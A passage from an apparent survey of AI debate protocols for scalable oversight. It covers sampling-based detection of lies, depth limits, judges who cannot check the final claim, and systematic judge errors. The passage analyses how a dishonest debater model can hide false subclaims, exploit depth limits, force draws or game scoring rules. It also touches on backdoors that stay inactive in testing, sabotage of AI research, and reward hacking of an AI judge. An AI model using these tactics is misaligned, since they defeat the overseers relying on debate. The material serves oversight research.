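Complexity theorists studied this measure long before anyone applied it to debate. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) describes it as a relaxed version of block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. Three sets of 17 papers fit into 66, so the block sensitivity is 3. Allowing fractions of blocks raises it to 3.9. Up to a constant factor, the measure equals the number of entries that a randomized verifier must read to check a claimed list of answers. In Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, such a verifier reads each entry with its own probability and rejects only if it finds a disagreement. Bob's weights work like these probabilities, except that he draws one entry at a time.

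### One run of the protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, a number of rounds d, and an upper limit on ρ. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Each round then has three steps.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't combine to give the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for the rule and her answers. If ρ is above the ceiling, she loses.
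3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim using the weights, and it becomes the claim for the next round.

After d rounds, the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the ruling.

Bob can't invent the objection in step 2, because ρ depends only on the agreed rule and answers that everyone can see. But ρ may be hard to calculate. A rule with q subclaims can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks, so the calculation is practical only if q is small or the rule is as regular as a majority vote.

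An honest Bob needs no opinion about any of the papers, and a short computer program could play his part. Alice's job is harder because she must answer all 99 subclaims correctly in every round. If she does, and her honest breakdown stays under the ceiling each time, she wins every run against any Bob.

### Why a lie survives only so often

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but she passes steps 1 and 2. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. The rule turns correct answers into a correct conclusion, so B contains at least one subclaim, and correcting exactly the answers in B would correct her conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most the ceiling, ρ, so Bob draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

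When Bob draws a wrong answer, the next round starts with that answer, and the same reasoning applies. Each of the d rounds has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing the error, so the chance of reaching a wrong answer at the leaf, where the judge catches it, is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. Adapting each breakdown to Bob's earlier draws doesn't help Alice, because the 1/ρ bound holds in every round whatever happened before.

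With a ceiling of 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) of catching a false answer, and he can repeat the debate on the same question. The chance that he fails to catch it in 190 runs is at most (63/64)¹⁹⁰, or about 5%, and increasing the number of runs to about 290 lowers that bound to about 1%. With 99 subclaims at every split, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but the judge rules on at most 190 of them in 190 runs.

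The next table shows how much the chance of exposing the error depends on the rule and on Alice's margin. The figures are for three-round debates with 99 subclaims at each split, assuming Alice lies as little as possible.

| Rule | Subclaims Alice says are true | False ones she needs | ρ | Chance of detection per run | Runs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
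| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| Majority | 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 1 in 770 | 2,300 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

Alice gives the same 99 answers in the first and last rows, but the lie is over 100,000 times harder to catch under the stricter rule. In the last row, Bob needs more runs than the tree has leaves, because random draws often land on the same leaf twice, so the judge would do better to read every leaf.

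In training, developers need to penalize lies often enough for the model to learn from the penalties, but they don't need to catch every lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* puts the number of debates needed at about qᵈ if Bob picks at random, with equal probability, from q subclaims of which one is false, and at about ρᵈ for its own protocol.

These figures assume that the judge never misjudges a leaf. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against a true leaf claim 1% of the time. An honest Alice would then have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs, so a single loss would no longer show that she lied. Developers would have to compare loss rates instead. A liar with the minimum risk of detection would lose about 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for an honest debater.

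Asking several people about each leaf would help. If three people each err independently 1% of the time and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 0.03%, and an honest Alice gets through all 190 runs about 94% of the time. Asking more people changes little if they tend to make the same mistake.

### Gains over prover-estimator debate

The protocol of Li and colleagues accepts the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, because the stability that prover-estimator debate requires is a limit on fractional block sensitivity. The same linear program measures how thinly a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts in prover-estimator debate and how well a dishonest Alice can hide a few false subclaims in the new protocol.

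The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee because its bound of ρ⁻ᵈ applies to each question, not just on average. Developers can make detection as likely as they want by repeating the debate about a question.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, provided Alice has a breakdown that stays under the ceiling. An honest Bob calculates his weights from the answers he sees, so he doesn't have to learn how a particular Alice tends to lie. Under a majority rule, he can do this easily for 99 subclaims, whereas the size of the Bob in the prover-estimator proof would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷.

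### Could a better protocol need fewer checks?

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can succeed with far fewer checks if the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask. Suppose a tree has three levels and ρ is at least 4 at every split. For any method that checks at most m leaves, a second possible set of human judgments reverses the answer to the main question but changes the method's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/64. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the method needs at least 58 checks. The sampling protocol's 190 runs are a little over three times that.

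The proof relies on sensitivity multiplying from one level to the next. Three levels with a ρ of 4 give the whole tree a ρ of at least 64, measured over its leaves. The method checks m leaves, so the leaves' chances of being checked add up to at most m, and some sensitive block of leaves must have a combined chance of at most m/64. Reversing the judgments in that block would change the main answer, but the method would usually check none of those leaves. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan studied how such measures multiply, and Li and colleagues note that this earlier theory leads to the same bound when the leaves are independent.

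The result holds even when the checking side can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, and has unlimited computing power. The bound applies to the particular tree in question, not just to the worst trees of a given size. It does require every leaf to contain a different question, because if they all contained the same one, a single check would settle them all.

The bound counts Bob's checks as well as the judge's. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, for example, the judge rules only once, but Bob may first have to check all qᵈ leaves to find the error.

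One way to get past the bound would be to know something about how the judgments are produced. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how one AI system can prove its answer to a verifier without an opponent. If the source the verifier consults behaves like a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to consult it only once, however fragile the argument is. The paper's example is a fixed database, which can be converted into this form. Human judgment has no known formula of this kind, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it.

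Chen and colleagues also have a method for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the answers is wrong. The verifier spot-checks answers, much as Bob does, and again needs no opponent. However, the whole computation must be specified in advance, whereas Alice can make up her breakdown during the debate. An opponent who knows where the lie is can also help, because he can ignore the weights and catch Alice in one run. Li and colleagues leave open whether some protocol could use such knowledge systematically.

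### Arguments in which every step must hold

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes objected that the protocol's stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct." She was responding to the original definition. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they take a lot of work to check.

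If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be correct, splitting it in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each level and a detection chance of 1 in 1,024. Splitting it into tenths three times gives a ρ of 10 at each level and a detection chance of 1 in 1,000. No other grouping does much better, because a liar needs only one false step, and the chance of drawing that step is about 1 in 1,000. Bob would need about 3,000 runs to catch the lie with 95% probability, which is more work than checking every step of the proof.

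The ceiling and the number of rounds together limit how long an honest proof can be. With a ceiling of 4 and three rounds, the proof can have at most 4³ = 64 steps, so an honest Alice whose proof needs 65 steps loses even if every step is correct. A majority argument can pass the same test with 970,299 leaves.

Li and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments. This is reasonable for a majority of 50 out of 99, but the ceiling also rejects less fragile claims. With a ceiling of 4, the smallest majority Alice can claim is 66 of 99. If exactly 60 papers support the theory, that is a majority, but ρ is about 5.5, so an honest Alice loses at once.

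Alice would do better to exaggerate. If she says that 66 papers support the theory, she passes the test, and Bob has only a 9% chance of drawing one of the six papers she misreported. Even if he draws one, she may avoid defeat in the later rounds, so her risk of losing a debate could be as low as 0.6%. Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice only if her honest argument passes the test, and here it doesn't. Raising the ceiling to 6 would let the honest argument pass, but Bob would then need about 650 runs instead of 190 for the same chance of detection.

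The defense also doesn't apply to mathematics, where a long chain of exact steps can be perfectly reliable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the claims that need human judgment.

When a computer can't check the steps in a chain, Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects an honest argument against mistaken rulings, but doesn't make a false step easier to find. Suppose Alice says that three people would each approve all 1,000 steps of an argument, which gives 3,000 answers. If one step is false, three of those answers are wrong, so Bob still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a wrong answer when he picks one at random.

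Many claims that matter for safety have this structure because they are true only if nothing is wrong anywhere. Suppose Alice claims that none of the 1,000 functions in a program contains a hidden backdoor. One backdoor makes her claim false, however good the evidence is about the other 999 functions, so ρ is 1,000 and random sampling is nearly useless. For ordinary bugs, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* would have Alice supply enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any single test. But a backdoor designed to stay inactive during testing would pass them all.

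This also matters for plans that use debate to show that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out one such plan and acknowledges that its protocol needs a stability assumption. A claim that a system doesn't behave dangerously in any of a million situations is as fragile as the claim about backdoors, unless the debaters can support it without a million separate checks.

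## How deep should a debate go before it is cut off?

If a debate has too few rounds, it ends on a claim that is still too large for the judge to check. But each extra round is another chance for the debate to enter a branch with no error. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, with a ρ of 4, a 95% chance of catching a lie requires about 190 runs with three rounds and about 770 with four.

### What sets the depth

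*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The debater who wrote the code traces through it to show the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a library, and the other debater cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in production. A person can look up that version, so the debate can stop there.

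If an argument has n steps, each split has q equal parts, and the judge can check m steps together, the debate needs about log_q(n/m) rounds, which is the number of times one can divide n/m by q before reaching 1. For a million steps and a judge who checks one at a time, that means 20 rounds of halving, 10 rounds with four parts per split (the most the OpenAI rules allow), or 6 rounds with ten parts. A judge who can check 32 steps at once saves only five rounds of halving.

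Each halving removes half of the steps still in dispute, so the debaters can find an error in a 1,024-step calculation in ten rounds. If they worked backwards from the conclusion one step at a time, they could need over 1,000 rounds to reach an error near the start. In general, n/2ᵏ of n steps remain in dispute after k halvings, so narrowing the dispute to one step takes log₂ n halvings.

Even simple statistics need this kind of depth. If Alice says that the highest of a million temperature readings was 31 degrees, Bob can refute her with a single reading of 32. But no single reading can refute her if she says that the average was 20.1 degrees when it was really 20.0. She has to state an average for each half of the data, and the two must average 20.1, so at least one of them is too high by at least 0.1. The same is true at every later split, down to a single reading that she has overstated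 by at least 0.1 degrees. Irving and colleagues note that the depth for such questions must grow at least logarithmically with the amount of data.

Stopping early leaves the judge with larger steps to assess. In Ought's experiment on film reviews, complex steps contributed to eight of the nine errors in which judges accepted a false claim. Making the steps simpler would require larger argument trees. Ought also compared three depths, though its judges rated every step of an argument instead of following one path. They classified 55% of the claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had both subclaims and quotations. Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the ratings, and its results don't show whether the second level really helped. Ought hoped that, in later work, arguments five levels deep could settle claims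 about whole collections of books.

### How wrong turns add up

Suppose that every false claim in Alice's argument rests on one false branch, and that Bob picks that branch 90% of the time. He reaches a false leaf only if he picks correctly in every round. His chance of doing so over seven rounds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

| Chance of a correct choice in each round | 3 rounds | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
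|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% | 82% |

To reach a false leaf in 90% of 20-round debates, Bob would have to choose correctly about 99.5% of the time in each round.

These figures assume that one wrong choice loses Bob the debate, which is true if Alice can defend the true branch with true claims at every later step. They also assume that Bob's mistakes are independent. If he is ignorant of one part of the subject, he may choose perfectly in most debates and fail in all the debates that depend on that part.

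Wider splits would help if they didn't make the choices much harder. Ten halvings and three ten-way splits both narrow about 1,000 steps down to one. At 90% accuracy, Bob gets all ten halvings right 35% of the time, so the ten-way splits are better if he gets each of them right more than about 70% of the time. A ten-way split also gives the judge a more complicated inference step to understand. Under the OpenAI limit of 250 characters, a claim and its ten subclaims would have about 23 characters each.

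Bob's accuracy may also depend on how deep the debate has gone. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. Suppose Alice overstates a count by 8 and spreads the excess evenly. After three halvings, her count for the disputed range is about one too high, whichever halves Bob has chosen. From then on, her count is wrong for only one half of each range, and Bob has to guess which until the ranges are small enough to count. If that takes seven more halvings, he has about a 1 in 128 chance of still being on a range with a false count. In general, he will probably miss every error if he has to make many more guesses than log₂ of the number of errors.

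### Losing the context

As the debate moves away from the original question, the judge also needs more background to understand the claim in dispute. In one of Ought's arguments, which was only two levels deep, the false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats," which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues to this were spread across the review, so the expert writing the rebuttal could hardly fit them into a short quotation.

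Judges can recover some context by reading the earlier rounds, but that takes time. Under the OpenAI rules, each round can contain up to 1,000 characters (about 160 words) of arguments and objections. A 20-round debate could therefore run to 3,200 words, but the team wanted judges to decide within ten minutes.

Irving and colleagues also considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100 statements. In theory this is enough, but they suspected that people who see an argument only in pieces may make more mistakes.

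### What each ending tells the judge

A debate that reaches its depth limit may end before the two sides have had a chance to resolve a disagreement. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge then sees objections without replies. An objection may be unanswered because it is right, or because the opponent had a good answer but no round left to give it.

If rounds remain but nobody challenges an objection, the judge can infer more. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that there was no other obvious objection they would have accepted. The researchers doubted these instructions partly because the reasoning is circular. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide this partly by predicting what the judge will infer.

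An agent's resignation, as in the vacation debate, is good evidence against its answer if the judge is open to argument, but an honest agent may also resign if the judge is stubborn.

Under Barnes and Christiano's later rules, the debate ends when neither debater will accept the score penalty for choosing the next branch. The judge can infer that neither expects to gain more than the penalty from another round, but not that they agree. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, and an honest debater is sure that an error exists but has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If finding it is worth 50 points, the expected gain is half a point, so the honest debater stops.

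### Proving that a question is too deep

Some questions need more rounds than the debate has. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting this, but only if the debater could justify it. In their example, Alice and Bob debate who would win a long game under perfect play, but they can show only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take longer than that to settle. The two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough. Otherwise, Alice has shown that it was too short.

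To show that Go is too deep to debate, Alice has to show that Bob can't avoid a long game, not just that long games exist. Professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves. Mathematicians have constructed artificial games with more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but these have no bearing on who wins between good players.

The 2018 paper illustrates the difference with two small games that end in a number, which one player wants to be high and the other low. They debate whether the low player can keep it to 4 or less, and they can show only two moves. In the first game, some lines of play last three moves, but the low player can always reach a 4 or a 2 within two, so the high player can't claim that the question is too deep. In the second game, the high player moves to a position where the low player can either end the game at 10, and lose the argument, or let it continue. The low player lets it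 continue, and the debate stops before the third move, which would have brought the number to 5. The high player has therefore shown that two moves can't settle the question.

This kind of proof requires Bob to be a strong player. If he misses a quick win, Alice can hold out for 100 moves in a game that a better player would have finished in 30. The proof also depends on the rules of the game, which determine what counts as a move.

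### Hiding behind the limit

In an ordinary argument, no such rules determine the size of a step, so a dishonest debater can use up rounds without making progress. Suppose Alice defends a false average of 1,024 readings in a ten-round debate. If she halves the readings each round, the dispute narrows to one reading. If she instead splits off one correct reading per round and puts her error in the rest, 1,014 readings are still in dispute after ten rounds. She can then say that the question was too deep, although she made it so. The debaters could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to split the readings into parts of about the same size.

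Even with equal splits, Alice can choose a longer argument. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw by resting their case on a very long computation. Five halvings reduce a 32-step computation to one step, but leave 32,768 steps of one that is about a million steps long. Alice can cancel the effect of each added round by doubling the length of the computation.

If judges accepted every plea that a question is too deep, debaters would have little reason to answer hard questions. Irving and colleagues noted that developers would notice if debaters made this plea so often that debates became useless. Developers might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice answers a question she should have called too deep and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

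A debater who knows the limit can also plan around it. Alice can wait until the last round to make a claim she can't defend, when Bob has no time to refute it. One round earlier, she can make a claim that would take two rounds to refute. Ending the debate at random would prevent this. If every round had a 10% chance of being the last, Alice would always face the same expected number of further rounds. But only 35% of debates would continue beyond ten rounds, so many would stop while the disputed claim was still too large to judge.

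### Fixed limits, shared limits and stopping by agreement

Most designs fix the depth in advance. The OpenAI team did so in its debates between people, and prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues do so in theory. A fixed limit has also proved useful in a related task, described in *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), in which language models look for unstated limitations in scientific papers. One model proposes a limitation, another defends the paper, and the first then revises or withdraws its criticism. A moderator can open a more specific criticism beneath it, but the researchers allowed only one such level. Going deeper found few additional limitations and substantially reduced precision, the share of reported limitations that were correct. This system explores many criticisms instead of basing a verdict on one path, so the best limit for a debate may be different.

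A shared limit would give the debaters a total number of rounds to divide among several branches, so they could use more rounds on the branches that need them. However, each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so dividing the rounds greatly reduces how many steps each branch can cover. Ten rounds on one branch can narrow 1,024 steps down to one, while five rounds on each of two branches can do this for only 32 steps in each. Shah's suggestion of following both debaters' arguments would have this problem if the total number of rounds stayed the same. The OpenAI rules and Ought's experiment both limited the depth of each path instead.

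Stopping by agreement saves rounds when the debaters have nothing useful left to dispute. OpenAI's 2019 rules combined it with a fixed limit, so debaters could finish early but couldn't go on forever. Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often debates ended because neither side would accept a penalty to continue, or whether judges did better than under a fixed limit.

Irving and colleagues suggested checking whether a limit is high enough by asking judges for their opinion at several points in the debate. If the last statements still change which side the judge favors, the debate hasn't settled the question. But a steady opinion can be wrong, particularly if the honest debater knows there is an error but can't find it.

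## Who wins when the judge cannot check the last step?

Theoretical work on debate assumes that the judge can rule on whatever claim comes last. Li and colleagues, for example, model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. But real judges sometimes can't assess the last claim, even when the debate has narrowed to ten words, so the debaters need a rule for deciding who wins.

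### Why a small claim can be hard to check

Sometimes the judge lacks context, as in Ought's example of the reviewer who called grown activists "rich kids." In other cases the debaters know something they can't argue for. Barnes and colleagues ran into this with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why, so they decided to avoid such questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* predicts the same difficulty in AI research, where a sense of which projects are promising may come from having seen many examples. A claim can also be uncertain for everyone, including the debaters.

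Unfamiliar concepts are a further obstacle, though a judge can sometimes get around them. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the proof thousands of pages long in which a critic calls Lemma 23.8 the first mistake. Suppose the debaters narrow their dispute to four statements from category theory, a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied:

1. A certain "free functor," which turns sets into groups, is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
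2. The forgetful functor is unique.
3. A functor's left adjoint is unique.
4. The free functor in statement 1 is unique.

The debaters agree on the first three statements, but the critic says the fourth is false. Even without knowing what a functor is, the judge can replace the unknown words with letters. X is the L of a G, there is only one G, and nothing has more than one L, so there is only one X and the critic is wrong.

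This shows that a person can check the form of an inference without understanding its subject. The judge accepts the first three statements only because the debaters agree on them, so the example doesn't show that those statements are true. The example is also a thought experiment, and Irving and colleagues expected it to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

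The word "unique" could hide such a flaw. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique because any two of them are interchangeable in a precise sense, which is weaker than saying only one exists. A debater who switched between these meanings could make a bad inference look valid, and a judge who treated the words as letters wouldn't notice. The method also works only where the reasoning follows fixed rules. Irving and colleagues pointed out that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalize.

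### Putting the burden of proof on one side

Suppose 100 debates end on claims that the judge can't check, and the claimant (the debater defending the claim) is honest in 70 of them. If the claimant loses whenever the judge can't confirm the claim, the judge decides 70 debates wrongly. If the challenger loses whenever the judge can't confirm the objection, the judge decides only 30 wrongly. But this 70–30 split won't last, because debaters adapt to the rule.

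When claimants bear the burden of proof, they have a reason to look for arguments that end in claims a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* puts the burden on Alice, the prover, because Bob, the estimator, wins if neither side can find a flaw. An honest Alice needs only one acceptable way of breaking down her claim, and training should push her to find it. But if none exists, she loses even though she is right. If Bob chooses the branch, he can also exploit the rule by looking for a true claim that the judge can't check. An honest argument with 64 leaves could then lose because the judge can't check one of them.

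When the challenger bears the burden of proof, a claimant can win with an error that nobody can find. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Beth Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and so should squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

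The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion simpler and more convincing. But using it would have required the judge to compare two whole arguments, and the team wanted a verdict on one small claim. They expected such verdicts to work better in subjects that the judge doesn't understand.

### OpenAI's arbitration rule

Under the OpenAI rules, the judge must always pick a winner of the last round. Two assumptions help when the judge can't check the claim directly.

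One way to decide is to rely on the assumption of honesty. Under the rules, the judge assumes that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims, though Barnes and colleagues say "at least one" elsewhere in the same document. Either way, a debater caught in a lie should lose, even if the judge can't assess the disputed claim. The researchers thought that spotting a lie would often be much easier than weighing the overall strength of the two cases. The assumption doesn't help if the judge finds no sign of lying on either side.

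In training, both debaters might lie, and catching one would then make the judge trust the other. Barnes and colleagues worried that even if honesty remains the best strategy, a model might not learn it if judges reward only complete honesty. A debater who cuts its lies from ten to one may still lose every time. A commenter replied that if debates end when someone catches a lie, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first, so lying less improves a debater's chances of winning. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points.

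The other assumption is that if a debater conceded an objection while rounds remained, the objection was probably valid. Barnes and colleagues doubted this, because a debater who is likely to lose has reason to raise even weak objections.

Suppose, as in their example, that the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. The dishonest debater then gains by raising an objection that would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges the objection and it becomes the subject of the next round, the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 85%. If conceding would leave that chance at 88%, the honest debater should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

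### Scoring confidence

A verdict that names only a winner also encourages gambling. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which makes the expected score worse but improves the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues worried that a losing debater might lie for the same reason. They suggested letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score.

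Suppose a debater can either make a careful argument that leaves the judge 40% confident in their side, or make a wild claim that has a 20% chance of raising this to 60% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 10%. If the side with more than 50% wins, the careful argument always loses and the wild claim wins a fifth of the time. If the score instead rises evenly with the judge's confidence, from −1 at 0% to 1 at 100%, the careful argument scores −0.2 and the wild claim averages −0.6. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes training with this kind of graded score, in which a judge who is 75% confident in one debater gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty.

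Debaters can also state their confidence. In the earlier example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks more accurate 98% of the time, so Barnes and Christiano scored confidence instead of counting wins.

Under a logarithmic score, each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be the case.

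| Outcome | Chance | Honest score | Dishonest score | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| Claim is false | 2% | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | 5.298 |

The honest debater's average lead is 0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298, or about 0.086 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The dishonest debater loses as much from one false claim as they gain from about 264 true ones.

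This works for any probability. If a claim is true with probability p, a debater who says q has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. The choice of formula matters because if debaters were scored by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would average 0.980 and the honest one 0.961.

The honest debater's advantage may take many debates to appear. About half the time, 34 such claims in a row will all be true, and the dishonest debater will stay ahead throughout. In long arguments, the difference in stated confidence may also be too small to matter, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

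More fundamentally, the score depends on whether the claim is true, and nobody can observe that for an uncheckable claim. If the judge's ruling is used instead, debaters learn to predict the ruling. Suppose 98% of such claims are true, but the judge notices only half of the false ones and so rules that 99% are true. The honest debater, who says 98%, still beats one who says 99.99%, by 0.033 nats on average. But a debater who says 99% beats the honest one by 0.003 nats, because a logarithmic score rewards honesty only to the extent that the judge is right.

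### Returning no answer

A judge who can't check the last claim could decline to answer the original question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, relies on this option. It sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the work. The developer trains the system through debate, preferably using the prover-estimator protocol. The sketch says that this protocol returns no answer when a question has no stable argument, so instability doesn't lead to false answers. It adds that the protocol won't be very useful if this happens for a large share of the questions that matter.

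*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a more limited way to detect such failures. If Alice can't support her answers with stable arguments that she understands, her average payoff falls below a known threshold. A low average payoff can show developers that training has failed on a set of questions, but it doesn't show users which individual answers to reject.

For research papers, the safety-case sketch adds a separate check. After further training, a copy of the model debates each paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This blocks many bad papers but also some good ones. A good paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 60% chance of passing ten, if the results are independent. Repetition doesn't help against a paper that exploits a mistake every judge makes, because it can pass all ten debates.

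Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to argue for "no answer" themselves, and not only when a question is too deep. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't answer with an advantage of Alaska the judge finds incomparable. The researchers were willing to accept honest ignorance, but thought a successful lie could be disastrous.

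Debaters may also abuse this option. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw by delaying or creating confusion. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and no answer 0, a debater with a 10% chance of winning expects −0.8 points from continuing. The debater could raise that expected score to 0 by making the last claim impossible to check.

Developers can avoid rewarding such a draw by separating the debaters' scores from what the user is told. A claimant who fails to support a claim can lose points while the user learns only that the question remains open. This discourages claimants from making confusing arguments without telling the user that an unproven claim is false. However, a dishonest challenger can still gain by making an honest claim look uncheckable.

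### When judges make the same mistake

A judge who is wrongly confident will answer rather than decline. In the safety-case sketch, random errors are expected to average out over training, but systematic errors, where judges tend to be wrong in the same direction, are not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people oversee AI models more capable than themselves.

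Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, teaching people to judge, and changing the instructions judges receive. They cited research in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions focused on what they knew instead of what they believed. The safety-case sketch proposes trial debates to measure judges' errors, but developers can check the verdicts only in fields with known answers, such as mathematics. A judge who does well there may do worse on other questions. Developers would also have to decide how much systematic error they can accept.

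Training can make even rare errors important. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a related effect in mathematics, where a single model trained on an AI judge's verdicts kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this problem. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that adding debate rounds also helped where optimization had led a model to exploit a judge's errors.

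*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for judges who are assumed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, when it is not known which ones. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones the judge gets wrong. If the debate depends on the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with his own. With ideal debaters, Alice can then win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions Bob could mark.

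Suppose each question is whether one of 99 papers supports a theory, the papers count equally, and ε is 5%. Bob can then overrule the judge on up to four papers. If 54 papers support the theory, Alice keeps at least 50, a majority, whatever he does. If only 53 support it, he can reduce her total to 49, and she loses although her claim is true.

A list of marked questions could be far too long to write down, so the post suggests using a saved copy of Bob called Cliff. During the debate, the debaters ask Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer to a given question, and reset him after each reply. They can check that he doesn't reject too many by testing him on a random sample. But Cliff has to work out which answers to reject before he knows how the debate will go, which could be very hard. The post also leaves open how well the rule would work for debaters with limited computing power.

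The limit on errors also depends on which questions people count. A judge could be right about 99% of ordinary questions and still be wrong about every leaf claim, if all the leaf claims that trained debaters produce fall in the other 1%. Developers can see which leaf claims the debaters produce, but they still have to make an assumption about how often judges get them right.

A commenter on the post gave a reason to doubt that many claims would survive Bob's objections. Suppose the judge can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny share of the questions about all programs bear on this one, so Bob can overrule the judge on every question that does. Alice then loses unless she can prove her answer without the judge's help.

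The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Another participant suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. The participant also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress, then lowering it slightly, but admitted that this option "isn't amazing." It would set the margin for error as high as it can go while the system still makes progress, which may be lower than the judges need. The safety-case sketch suggests protecting against errors more directly by letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people are likely to misjudge, though developers would first have to know which kinds those are.

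## How can a debater avoid being pinned down?

Narrowing works only if the dishonest debater keeps defending the claim the honest debater attacked. A debater who can change the subject, or change what the claim means, may never have to defend anything false. Barnes and colleagues saw this often in their early physics debates, and researchers have since proposed rules against both tactics.

### Ignoring the question

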